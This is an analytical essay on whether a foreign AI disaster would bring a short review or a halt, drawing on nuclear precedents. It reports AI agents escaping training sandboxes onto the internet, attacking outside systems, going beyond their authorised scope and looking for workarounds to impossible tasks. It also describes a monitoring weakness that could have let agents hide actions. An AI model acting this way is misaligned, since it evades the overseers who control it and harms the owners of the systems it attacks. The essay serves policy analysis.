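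The new monitoring alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. This is a continuing expense, unlike American reactor owners' one-time purchase of pumps.

The second trigger was Astra, an OpenAI model that had not been involved in the breach. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

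OpenAI did not give a start date for the pause in its largest run. If the pause began on 20 July, when OpenAI traced the breach to its own agents, it lasted less than six weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company restarted the run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller experiments. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pauses and extra safety work had delayed Astra by some weeks. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September.

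OpenAI supported its decision to release Astra with tests based on the breach. It gave models very hard tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

A British test was less reassuring. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release Astra completed unrequested attacks on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This result and OpenAI's can both be right, because OpenAI counted attempts in one kind of task while the British institute counted completed attacks in another, and a more capable model completes more of what it starts. But the British result makes it hard to generalize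 from OpenAI's count of zero.

### The September pause and its terms

OpenAI paused training again after 20 September, when an agent in a training run used a configuration error to get online and contacted another company's chatbot. Early reports differed on the cause of the pause. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), linked it to incidents on US government websites that summer. OpenAI later attributed it to the September escape.

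OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October, when it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's figure of 11 days for the length of the pause. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, so for 22 days people outside the company could reasonably have thought that training was still paused.

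OpenAI resumed training without live internet access. Its models now train on stored copies of web pages and in simulated online environments, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). The restriction has no end date. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI intends to keep it until it has adequate safeguards. This leaves the company to decide what is adequate.

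Many people had been asking AI companies to disconnect their models. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer replied in September that training needs many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that separating data centres from the internet would practically mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety gains justified this burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI avoided most of this burden by disconnecting its models and leaving its researchers connected.

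OpenAI had good reason to be stricter. After the Hugging Face breach, it had left a few connections open for services such as logging and authentication. During the September pause, it had teams of agents attack its defences, and they found weaknesses in almost all of those services. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses. OpenAI said it repaired what the agents found, and that no route to the internet was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors.

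Outsiders could confirm only part of this. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the repairs.

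Training resumed, but OpenAI did not go ahead with its next planned release. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, says the company was still holding the model back and still training without live internet access. This was the closest any of the companies came to a halt, but it applied only to the release of one model.

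### Anthropic's quieter pauses

In mid-August, Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some training environments and cybersecurity tests. The statements are consistent because Anthropic never stopped training altogether, but a reader of only the first would have underestimated how much it had paused.

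Anthropic set different conditions for restarting different kinds of work. It resumed its own cybersecurity tests after building a system that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. Outside testers had to accept new practices, including a sandbox without internet access by default and instructions that state what is off limits. Anthropic also wants them to check that each task has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it.

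Anthropic's most thorough review came before the July incidents. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because it was creating environments faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of them and readmitted those only after they were fixed. China did much the same in 2011, when it stopped approving new reactors while it inspected the ones it already had.

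Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions the transfers alongside the pauses, but most teams had met their criteria by early summer. The transfers were therefore not a response to the incidents, and they did not prevent them. Anthropic said it had paid too little attention to evaluations, especially those run by outsiders, and later added that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

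### Governments outside the United States

Almost every government that reacted strongly to Fukushima had reactors of its own to inspect, but most governments have no frontier AI developer in their country. They can restrict the use of a foreign model on their territory, but they cannot stop a developer in California from training it.

Australia's parliament opened an inquiry after AI agents from abroad reached a public service there. Such an inquiry can question witnesses and recommend laws, but it cannot make a foreign developer change how it trains its models.

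The European Commission began with the mildest of its powers over AI, sending binding requests for information. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, fine them for misleading answers and, if necessary, require them to restrict or withdraw a model. This is more power than it had over reactors in 2011. The Commission could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face breach. The Act applies to models sold or offered in the EU, so the Commission's authority is less certain over an unreleased research model like the one mainly responsible for the breach.

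Britain contributed the most technical evidence. The European nuclear stress tests were mostly calculations on paper, but evaluators have to run an AI model to find out what it does. Because of this, a model acted without permission on the live internet while the AI Security Institute was testing it for dangerous behaviour.

Britain was slower to legislate. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* listed no bill on frontier models. A week later, on 14 September, parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks...* (2026), which called for a broad AI bill and a single regulator.

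China has leading AI developers, so it could have ordered a domestic halt, but there is no sign that it did. Its main response was diplomatic. On 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel to communicate about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's own statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Countries agreed in 1986, a few months after Chernobyl, to notify one another of nuclear accidents with effects across borders. AI has no equivalent treaty, so the channel could matter in a serious accident.

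None of these governments is known to have responded to the incidents by ordering its own developers to stop training or releasing models, or by banning an American model.

### The home government

The US government did cause one shutdown in 2026, but a month before the Hugging Face breach and for a different reason. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic published the safety report for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone to be sure of complying, presumably because it could not quickly check every user's nationality.

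Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it replied that the method had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying such a standard to all developers would stop nearly every new release. It also said that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process. Anthropic had an obvious interest in presenting the evidence as weak. Its objection to the process is stronger, because a company cannot fix a fault it has not been told about.

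The suspension was temporary. By the end of August, Fable 5 had customers again and selected partners had access to Mythos 5. But the case shows how quickly a government can act when it already has the legal power. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 in the afternoon and announced its compliance the same day. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. A foreign government had switched off a product that customers abroad were using, which no government could do to another country's reactors in 2011.

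The US government responded less forcefully to the agents that broke into outside systems. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra. Members of Congress responded with proposals, including an AI Kill Switch Act publicised by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. On 30 September, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed that it was investigating the leading developers. The investigation apparently began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, so the breach does not seem to have prompted it.

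On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and not legally binding. The American nuclear task force warned in 2011 against using industry promises in place of rules. The promise of an external auditor is still an improvement if the companies keep it, because OpenAI and Anthropic had otherwise chosen who examined them.

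### Reviews without a regulator

The companies followed most of the steps of review-and-resume. They looked for weaknesses, added safeguards and restarted without going back to their old rules. But no regulator was involved. In France, EDF examined its own reactors, and the nuclear regulator, ASN, then ordered legally binding improvements. OpenAI, by contrast, decided on its own when to stop, what to repair and when to restart, and told the public afterwards.

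These pauses also cost the companies little money compared with what a longer one might, so they are weak evidence of how long a company would stop once its losses became serious. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and each risked losing customers to the other. Anthropic has asked for a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development across the industry, which suggests it does not trust competing companies to slow down enough on their own.

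The fact that no government ordered a halt is even weaker evidence of how governments would respond to a future disaster. The 1999 flood at the Le Blayais nuclear plant hurt nobody, and no foreign government closed a reactor because of it. Nobody could have inferred from this how Germany would respond to Fukushima.

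## Would a foreign AI disaster bring a review or a halt?

The governments that reviewed their reactors after Fukushima already had inspectors, licences, written standards and the power to make owners act. After an AI disaster abroad, most governments would have few of these for AI. That would make a quick and credible review harder, but it would not make a halt easier, because a government needs much the same powers and experts to impose a halt and decide when to lift it.

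An AI disaster abroad would also be less remote than Fukushima was, because the model that caused it could be running in other countries' banks and hospitals on the same day. Reactor owners outside Japan had, at most, reactors similar in design to those that melted down.

### What a government would have to work with

| What a review or a stop needs | Reactors in 2011 | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
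|---|---|---|
| An inspector | A national regulator | A few public institutes, private evaluators whom the companies let in, and the companies themselves |
| Something to inspect | A plant and its licence documents | A model, its training environments, its monitoring, and whatever customers have connected to it |
| A standard for restarting | The design basis plus new requirements | Mostly each company's own safety framework |
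| Someone who can order a stop | The regulator or the government | The developer's home government, if it has a suitable law; elsewhere, at most a ban on local sale or use |
| Approvals to freeze | Permits for sites, construction and operation | Hardly any for training |

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) write that private companies largely control the testing of AI models, so few outsiders can check the results. They want governments to give the public institutes a formal role in a crisis that goes beyond advice.

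Those inspectors would also have trouble finding the cause. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want governments to stop the development of AI far smarter than people. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they contrast AI companies with NASA. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaking coolant line and changed the spacecraft. They say AI companies retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning what caused it.

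The 2026 investigations went further than that, at least in tracing how several agents escaped. But inspectors would need to know both how an agent got onto the internet and why it attacked anything once it was there, and the second is harder to find out.

Setting a standard for restarting would be even harder. A reactor owner can show that a generator will stay dry in a flood of a given height, but nobody has an equivalent measure for AI. At a conference in Singapore, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution called the evidence from current tests thin, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a 'Chernobyl moment', experts warn*. She also warned that agents may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said developers should have to provide evidence that their systems are safe enough, as in medicine and aviation.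 That requirement would not settle how much evidence is enough.

### What would a freeze on new approvals freeze?

China froze nuclear approvals by withholding permits. Few governments license the training of AI models, so most would first have to impose a ban and define exactly what it covers. China comes closest to having AI approvals it could freeze, because companies there must register public chatbots with the authorities before release.

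A government could forbid the release of new models, training runs above a certain size, or new uses in places such as power grids. A freeze on releases would be most like China's freeze, since existing models would keep running. But companies could keep training new models and using them internally, just as Chinese builders kept finishing reactors. An unreleased model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, so such a freeze would not have prevented it.

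A limit on training would reach such models, but it would be harder to enforce. Ordinary businesses use the same chips and data centres as AI developers, and a company could describe an AI project as something else. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job because reactors are large and uranium is radioactive.

Without a trusted inspector, a government's review could check very little. The government might announce 90 days of inspections and then rely on the developer's own report because it has nobody to send. The European stress tests also began with the plant owners' reports, but outsiders then checked them.

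A stop could also go wrong by having no agreed end. China set conditions in 2011 for resuming approvals, but a government that stopped an AI developer "until it is safe" would have set none. The stop might then end when the public lost interest, or continue for years because no official wanted to approve a restart.

### Peer review on the nuclear model

Several people have proposed filling the gap with inspectors from the industry itself. The American nuclear industry created INPO in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, and experts from each company began inspecting the other companies' plants. David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on INPO's advisory board, proposed an AI version in the L.A. Times in September 2026. He thinks INPO succeeded because it stuck to learning about new risks and did not punish companies that broke rules. He would start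 with the big companies working in the United States and expand from there.

Victor also says that companies regulate themselves partly because they fear the government will otherwise regulate them more harshly. He adds that the American government seems to have lost its ability to make that threat. This weakens his own proposal, because without a regulator to back the inspectors, a company that dislikes their findings can leave.

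Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies disasters at the University of Bath, favors a larger role for government. In Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, he calls the AI companies hostages of one another, because an accident at one would damage them all. American support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, after an accident at one plant. He wants competitors to test one another's models before release, with independent auditors and a government that enforces the results. He concedes that companies could use such a system to hold back smaller rivals or avoid binding rules.

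OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. Their model is FINRA, a private body that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. But the companies hope to launch theirs by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

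Peer review also failed to prevent the accident at Fukushima. After Chernobyl, reactor owners set up a worldwide association similar to INPO. TEPCO was a member but left its switchgear in a basement by the sea.

A working system in which AI companies inspect one another, as nuclear operators do, would probably make a short review more likely after a disaster, because ministers could send in competent people the next day. But if the company responsible had recently passed such an inspection, the disaster would discredit the inspectors as well.

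### Why governments might choose a short review

The simplest reason governments would not halt AI is that they would not want to lose the technology. Wilkinson and colleagues describe middle-sized powers that worry more about access to frontier AI than about strict rules, and a European Union whose focus has moved from safety towards competitiveness. A government whose companies rely on a foreign model would feel the harm from a ban immediately.

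The nuclear record gives this argument only limited support. A country's dependence on reactors did not predict whether it would give them up, though the difficulty of replacing them helped determine how quickly it did so. AI models are easier to replace than power stations, as long as a competitor sells a similar one. A government could therefore ban one company's model with fairly little disruption, but not all of them. Governments would probably suspend the model that caused the disaster and keep using the others.

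Rivalry is a stronger reason, and there was little of it in nuclear power. Germany gave its neighbours no military advantage by closing reactors. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States and China both see AI as a source of strategic power. They say the United States has no incentive to limit its industry by treaty, and China cannot accept outside inspectors with access to a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work. After an American disaster, Chinese officials could blame American carelessness and carry on, much as reactor owners in 2011 pointed to lax regulation in Japan.

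The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September was still under development in November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that month that the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The channel could warn a government early about an accident, but it would not let either government check that the other had stopped training.

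Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a warning shot, an event short of global catastrophe that makes a larger danger visible, would lead governments to act against the danger the two fear most, superintelligent AI. They argue that people could blame the event on something else. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could say that misuse had been the real risk all along and ask for permission to build better defences faster. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, companies could say that a smarter model would not have fallen for it. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a superintelligent AI would not make a clumsy mistake that left people time to respond, so any warning would come from a weaker system and sceptics could call it irrelevant.

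Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is COVID-19. Scientists still dispute whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, but governments might have banned the riskiest experiments on viruses because of that possibility alone. They observe that this research continued largely unrestricted, with little benefit to anyone. Soares had already used the pandemic in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) to argue that governments would respond inadequately to AI.

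This view is slightly too pessimistic. After Fukushima, regulators could also blame a local culprit and an unusual tsunami, but they still ordered new pumps, generators and vents. Shifting the blame tends to narrow a review to the agreed cause, but it doesn't necessarily prevent one.

A run of small accidents could also get people used to them. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a warning is more likely to work if it comes early enough for people to act, makes a strong impression, and is sudden and surprising. A series of escapes like those of 2026, each slightly worse than the last, would not be sudden or surprising.

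### Why they might order a halt

lc (2022), a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss the dangers of AI, made an early case for expecting a halt. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* replied to people who cited COVID-19 as proof that governments ignore disasters. lc argued that the public would have a company to blame for an AI disaster, whereas a pandemic looks like a natural event. If the media could blame one laboratory for millions of deaths, lc expected something close to a shutdown of AI research. lc thought the response would resemble the one after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with new agencies, larger budgets and a misdirected war.

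Rob Bensinger, then at the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, replied that the post's title was "too confident". He thought a warning shot could delay the most powerful AI or bring it closer, and that nobody knew which. He was more confident that it would not turn a civilisation that was handling AI badly into one that handled it well. lc agreed with that last point, so they disagreed mainly about whether governments would act forcefully.

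Donald Hobson, another commenter, questioned whether the public would ever learn who was responsible. He imagined a nuclear warhead exploding in a city. In his scenario, some experts blame an AI that hacked the controls, while others blame terrorists or an accident. A year later the evidence points to an AI, but nobody knows which one, and the explosion is no longer news.

lc's main precedent was Three Mile Island, which is a poor guide to a foreign disaster. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of events that changed technology policy, notes that American safety rules were already tightening before the accident and that companies had already cancelled many plants. France and Japan went on building reactors. The case therefore supports a strong reaction in the country where the accident happens much better than a strong reaction elsewhere. The 2001 attacks did change rules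 around the world, on financial monitoring for example. But American airliners were flying again within days, with stricter security, which is review-and-resume.

Russell, speaking in Singapore, made a similar prediction about public anger. He said that after a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster, people would say "shut it down" and trillions of dollars of investment would go to waste. Tangermann writes in *Blast Radius* that some AI executives share this worry. But Chernobyl itself had that effect on nuclear power in only a few countries, such as Italy.

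A better precedent for a halt abroad is Europe's reaction to genetically modified crops. AI Impacts links European opposition to these crops to the spread of mad cow disease to people in Britain, made public in the mid-1990s, and to the announcement there in 1997 of Dolly, the cloned sheep. Neither event involved a modified crop, and the cloning harmed nobody. Yet opposition rose by at least ten percentage points in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, supermarkets removed the products, and national bans led to an informal EU-wide freeze on approvals. The EU later approved many such crops for import but hardly any for planting.

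Other causes surely contributed, so this is weak evidence about the effect two events can have. It still shows that an approval freeze can spread across borders even when the technology itself has killed no one. European farmers had hardly begun to plant these crops, so the freeze cost them little. Stopping new AI models would cost more, but the cost would be closer to that of refusing a new crop than to that of switching off working power stations.

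Governments also have a reason to fear AI that did not apply to reactors. A reactor contains a known amount of fuel, so engineers can at least estimate the worst release. The next AI accident could involve a much more capable system than the last, and nobody can put a convincing limit on the damage. Some members of Germany's Ethics Commission made this argument about nuclear power, but it applies better to AI.

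Some people concerned about AI go further and argue that politicians will act to save their own lives, perhaps even before a disaster. A minister can expect to survive the next nuclear accident or financial crisis, but if ministers came to believe that a single AI accident could kill everyone, these people argue, they would treat it like the threat of war. The argument's best example is nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had exploded one. After 1945 the Americans and the Soviets both said they wanted to abolish nuclear weapons.

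But the two countries could not agree on how to do it, and together they built tens of thousands of warheads. Leaders who feared for their lives concluded that staying ahead was the safest course. If AI frightens leaders in the same way, they might restrict private companies and speed up their own military programmes.

Whether a foreign AI disaster leads to a halt may depend more on preparation than on fear. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the United States responded to the 2001 attacks by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. They think politicians could similarly use a small AI disaster to ban superintelligence, if enough of them were ready. Germany's exit from nuclear power fits this pattern, since its phase-out law was already nine years old at the time of Fukushima. Opponents of frontier AI would need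 a similarly complete plan before the disaster, including which developers must stop and who checks that they do.

### What it would take to stop together

A government that feared losing a race would find a halt easier to accept if its rivals stopped too. A comparison of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19 suggests five conditions that help a crisis lead to an international agreement.

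| Condition | Where it helped, or was missing | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An institution that can bring countries together | After Chernobyl, the IAEA produced two treaties within five months | No equivalent body |
| A clear cause | The origin of COVID-19 remains in dispute | Good if the developer keeps records and admits fault |
| Harm that crosses borders | Three Mile Island did its damage at home and led to no treaty | Likely, since models and networks cross borders |
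| Governments with matching interests | Rivalry weakened the pandemic treaty, which the United States did not join | Poor between the United States and China |
| A remedy ready to use | Industry had substitutes for the gases that damaged the ozone layer | Partial; companies can isolate models but cannot prove them safe |

Judging by these conditions, a quick treaty to stop AI development is unlikely, and each government would mostly act alone. The conditions are only a rough guide, because they come from a few cases and overlap a good deal. They also concern treaties, and a single government can order a halt at home without meeting all of them.

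Wilkinson and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that a crisis may be the only thing that can break the deadlock over AI. They think the outcome depends on how leaders describe the crisis, who has legitimate authority, which institutions exist and whether interests align. They recommend drafting treaties in advance and building tools to shut models down in an emergency. Their best example is the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to much stricter international rules for banks. But that crisis hit all the major economies at once, and central banks and finance ministries already had the powers to respond. Neither would be true of an AI disaster that hurt only one of the two leading powers.

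### How much AI would change during a review

AI changes much faster than reactors do, so a review or halt of the same length would have different consequences for each. METR measures AI progress by the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. This length doubled about every seven months on average from 2019 to 2025. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the recent doubling time at about four months.

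If the length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) during a pause of *t* months. The table applies this formula to three periods from the nuclear record, starting with a hypothetical model that can handle a 16-hour task, or two working days.

| Period | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days: the American task force's review | 0.75 doublings, 1.7-fold, to 27 hours | 0.43 doublings, 1.3-fold, to 22 hours |
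| Almost 12 months: from that review's start to the first American orders | 2.9 doublings, 7.5-fold, to 121 hours | 1.7 doublings, 3.2-fold, to 51 hours |
| 19 months: China's approval freeze | 4.75 doublings, 27-fold, to 430 hours | 2.7 doublings, 6.6-fold, to 105 hours |

At the faster rate, a country that stopped for 19 months would restart with a model that could do two days of work, while its rivals' models could do nearly eleven weeks of work. At the slower rate, the rivals' models could do between two and three weeks. A 90-day pause would leave the country only a little behind at either rate.

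The most important assumption behind these figures is that rivals continue at the old pace. If every developer stopped training and research, nobody would fall behind. The figures also assume that the trend holds, but it could slow if money or chips run short, or speed up as AI does more of the research. Task length measures ability, mostly on software work, so a 27-fold increase does not mean 27 times the danger. The gap also overstates the lasting loss, because a country that restarts can copy its rivals' methods and buy newer chips.

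China could tolerate a 19-month freeze because a reactor runs for 40 years or more, so the delay was at most about 4% of its working life. AI companies replace their best models within months, so a freeze that long could outlast several generations. If it covered only releases, companies might train much more capable models in private during it. The first release after the freeze could then be a far bigger jump than any the public had seen, which a cautious government would want to avoid.

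Inspectors would have a similar problem. An AI rule that took as long to issue as the first American orders after Fukushima might apply to models nobody used any more.

However, AI systems can also be faster to repair than reactors. OpenAI found and fixed weaknesses in its training environment during an 11-day pause, while EDF is still building the French hardened core after 15 years. A competent 90-day review of AI could therefore achieve more than a 90-day review of reactors. But 90 days would not be enough to solve a problem that researchers do not yet understand, such as how to train a model never to attack systems outside its task.

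### Three possible disasters

How governments respond to a disaster depends on its type and the certainty about its cause, as well as the death toll. The United States invaded two countries after about 3,000 people died on 11 September 2001, but research on dangerous viruses remained largely unrestricted after COVID-19 killed over a million Americans. History therefore does not support the guesses, made in online discussions, that it would take 100,000 or a million deaths to stop AI development.

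Suppose first that an American company loses control of some AI agents during a test. The agents spread through hospital networks in Poland and shut them down for four days, and 40 patients die. The company's records show exactly what happened, and it admits fault. Poland might ban the company's models for a long time. Other governments would probably suspend the model involved, demand answers from its developer, and allow it back within weeks or months, with new rules for tests. Few would stop other companies from training or releasing models.

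The evidence for a short review is strongest here, though only moderate. Most countries responded to Fukushima with a short review, and no government is known to have ordered a general halt after the incidents of 2026. In 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. Governments responded by strengthening their cybersecurity agencies. But WannaCry was a tool released by criminals or spies, and nobody has seen how the public would react to the first deaths caused by an AI acting on its own.

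In a second case, an engineered virus kills 300,000 people across several continents. Investigators suspect that a small group designed it with the help of a freely downloadable AI model, but the group has destroyed its computers and experts disagree about how much the model helped. Governments would most likely respond with narrow restrictions on what models may say about biology, on free downloads of models, and on companies that sell synthetic DNA. They might also spend more on AI to develop vaccines. A general halt to AI training seems unlikely, because companies could blame the criminals and many officials would agree.

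The evidence for this is weak, since it comes mostly from COVID-19. A deliberate attack would produce more anger than a virus of disputed origin. Much of that anger would be directed at the attackers, but some might be directed at the company that published the model, especially if it had ignored warnings. A court case or a leaked document could then make the second case more like the third.

In the third case, a developer loses control of an AI system in January, and the system shuts down power grids in a dozen countries, including parts of the United States and China. Sixty thousand people die. The developer confirms that its system was responsible and cannot rule out that copies are still running. Many governments would probably shut down that company's systems at once, and at least some would forbid new training of frontier models with no date for restarting. They would be responding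 to mass deaths with a known cause and a credible fear of something worse, and the United States and China, the two main rivals, would have the same reason to stop.

This case also has the least evidence, because no accident with a modern technology has resembled it. Chernobyl comes closest because its effects crossed borders, and most countries with reactors kept them running. But the share of countries that left nuclear power after Fukushima, four of 29, probably understates how strongly governments would react to a new technology's first disaster. At least one leading AI power seems more likely than not to impose a halt, but nothing in the record shows how long it would last.

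Japan may be the closest guide, since the AI disaster would have happened at home for a dozen countries, as Fukushima did for Japan. Japan ran no reactors for almost two years before it restarted some of them. If only some countries stopped AI training for two years, and the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months elsewhere, it would double six times there, a 64-fold increase. A government that expected this would press its rivals to stop too, or restart its own training early.
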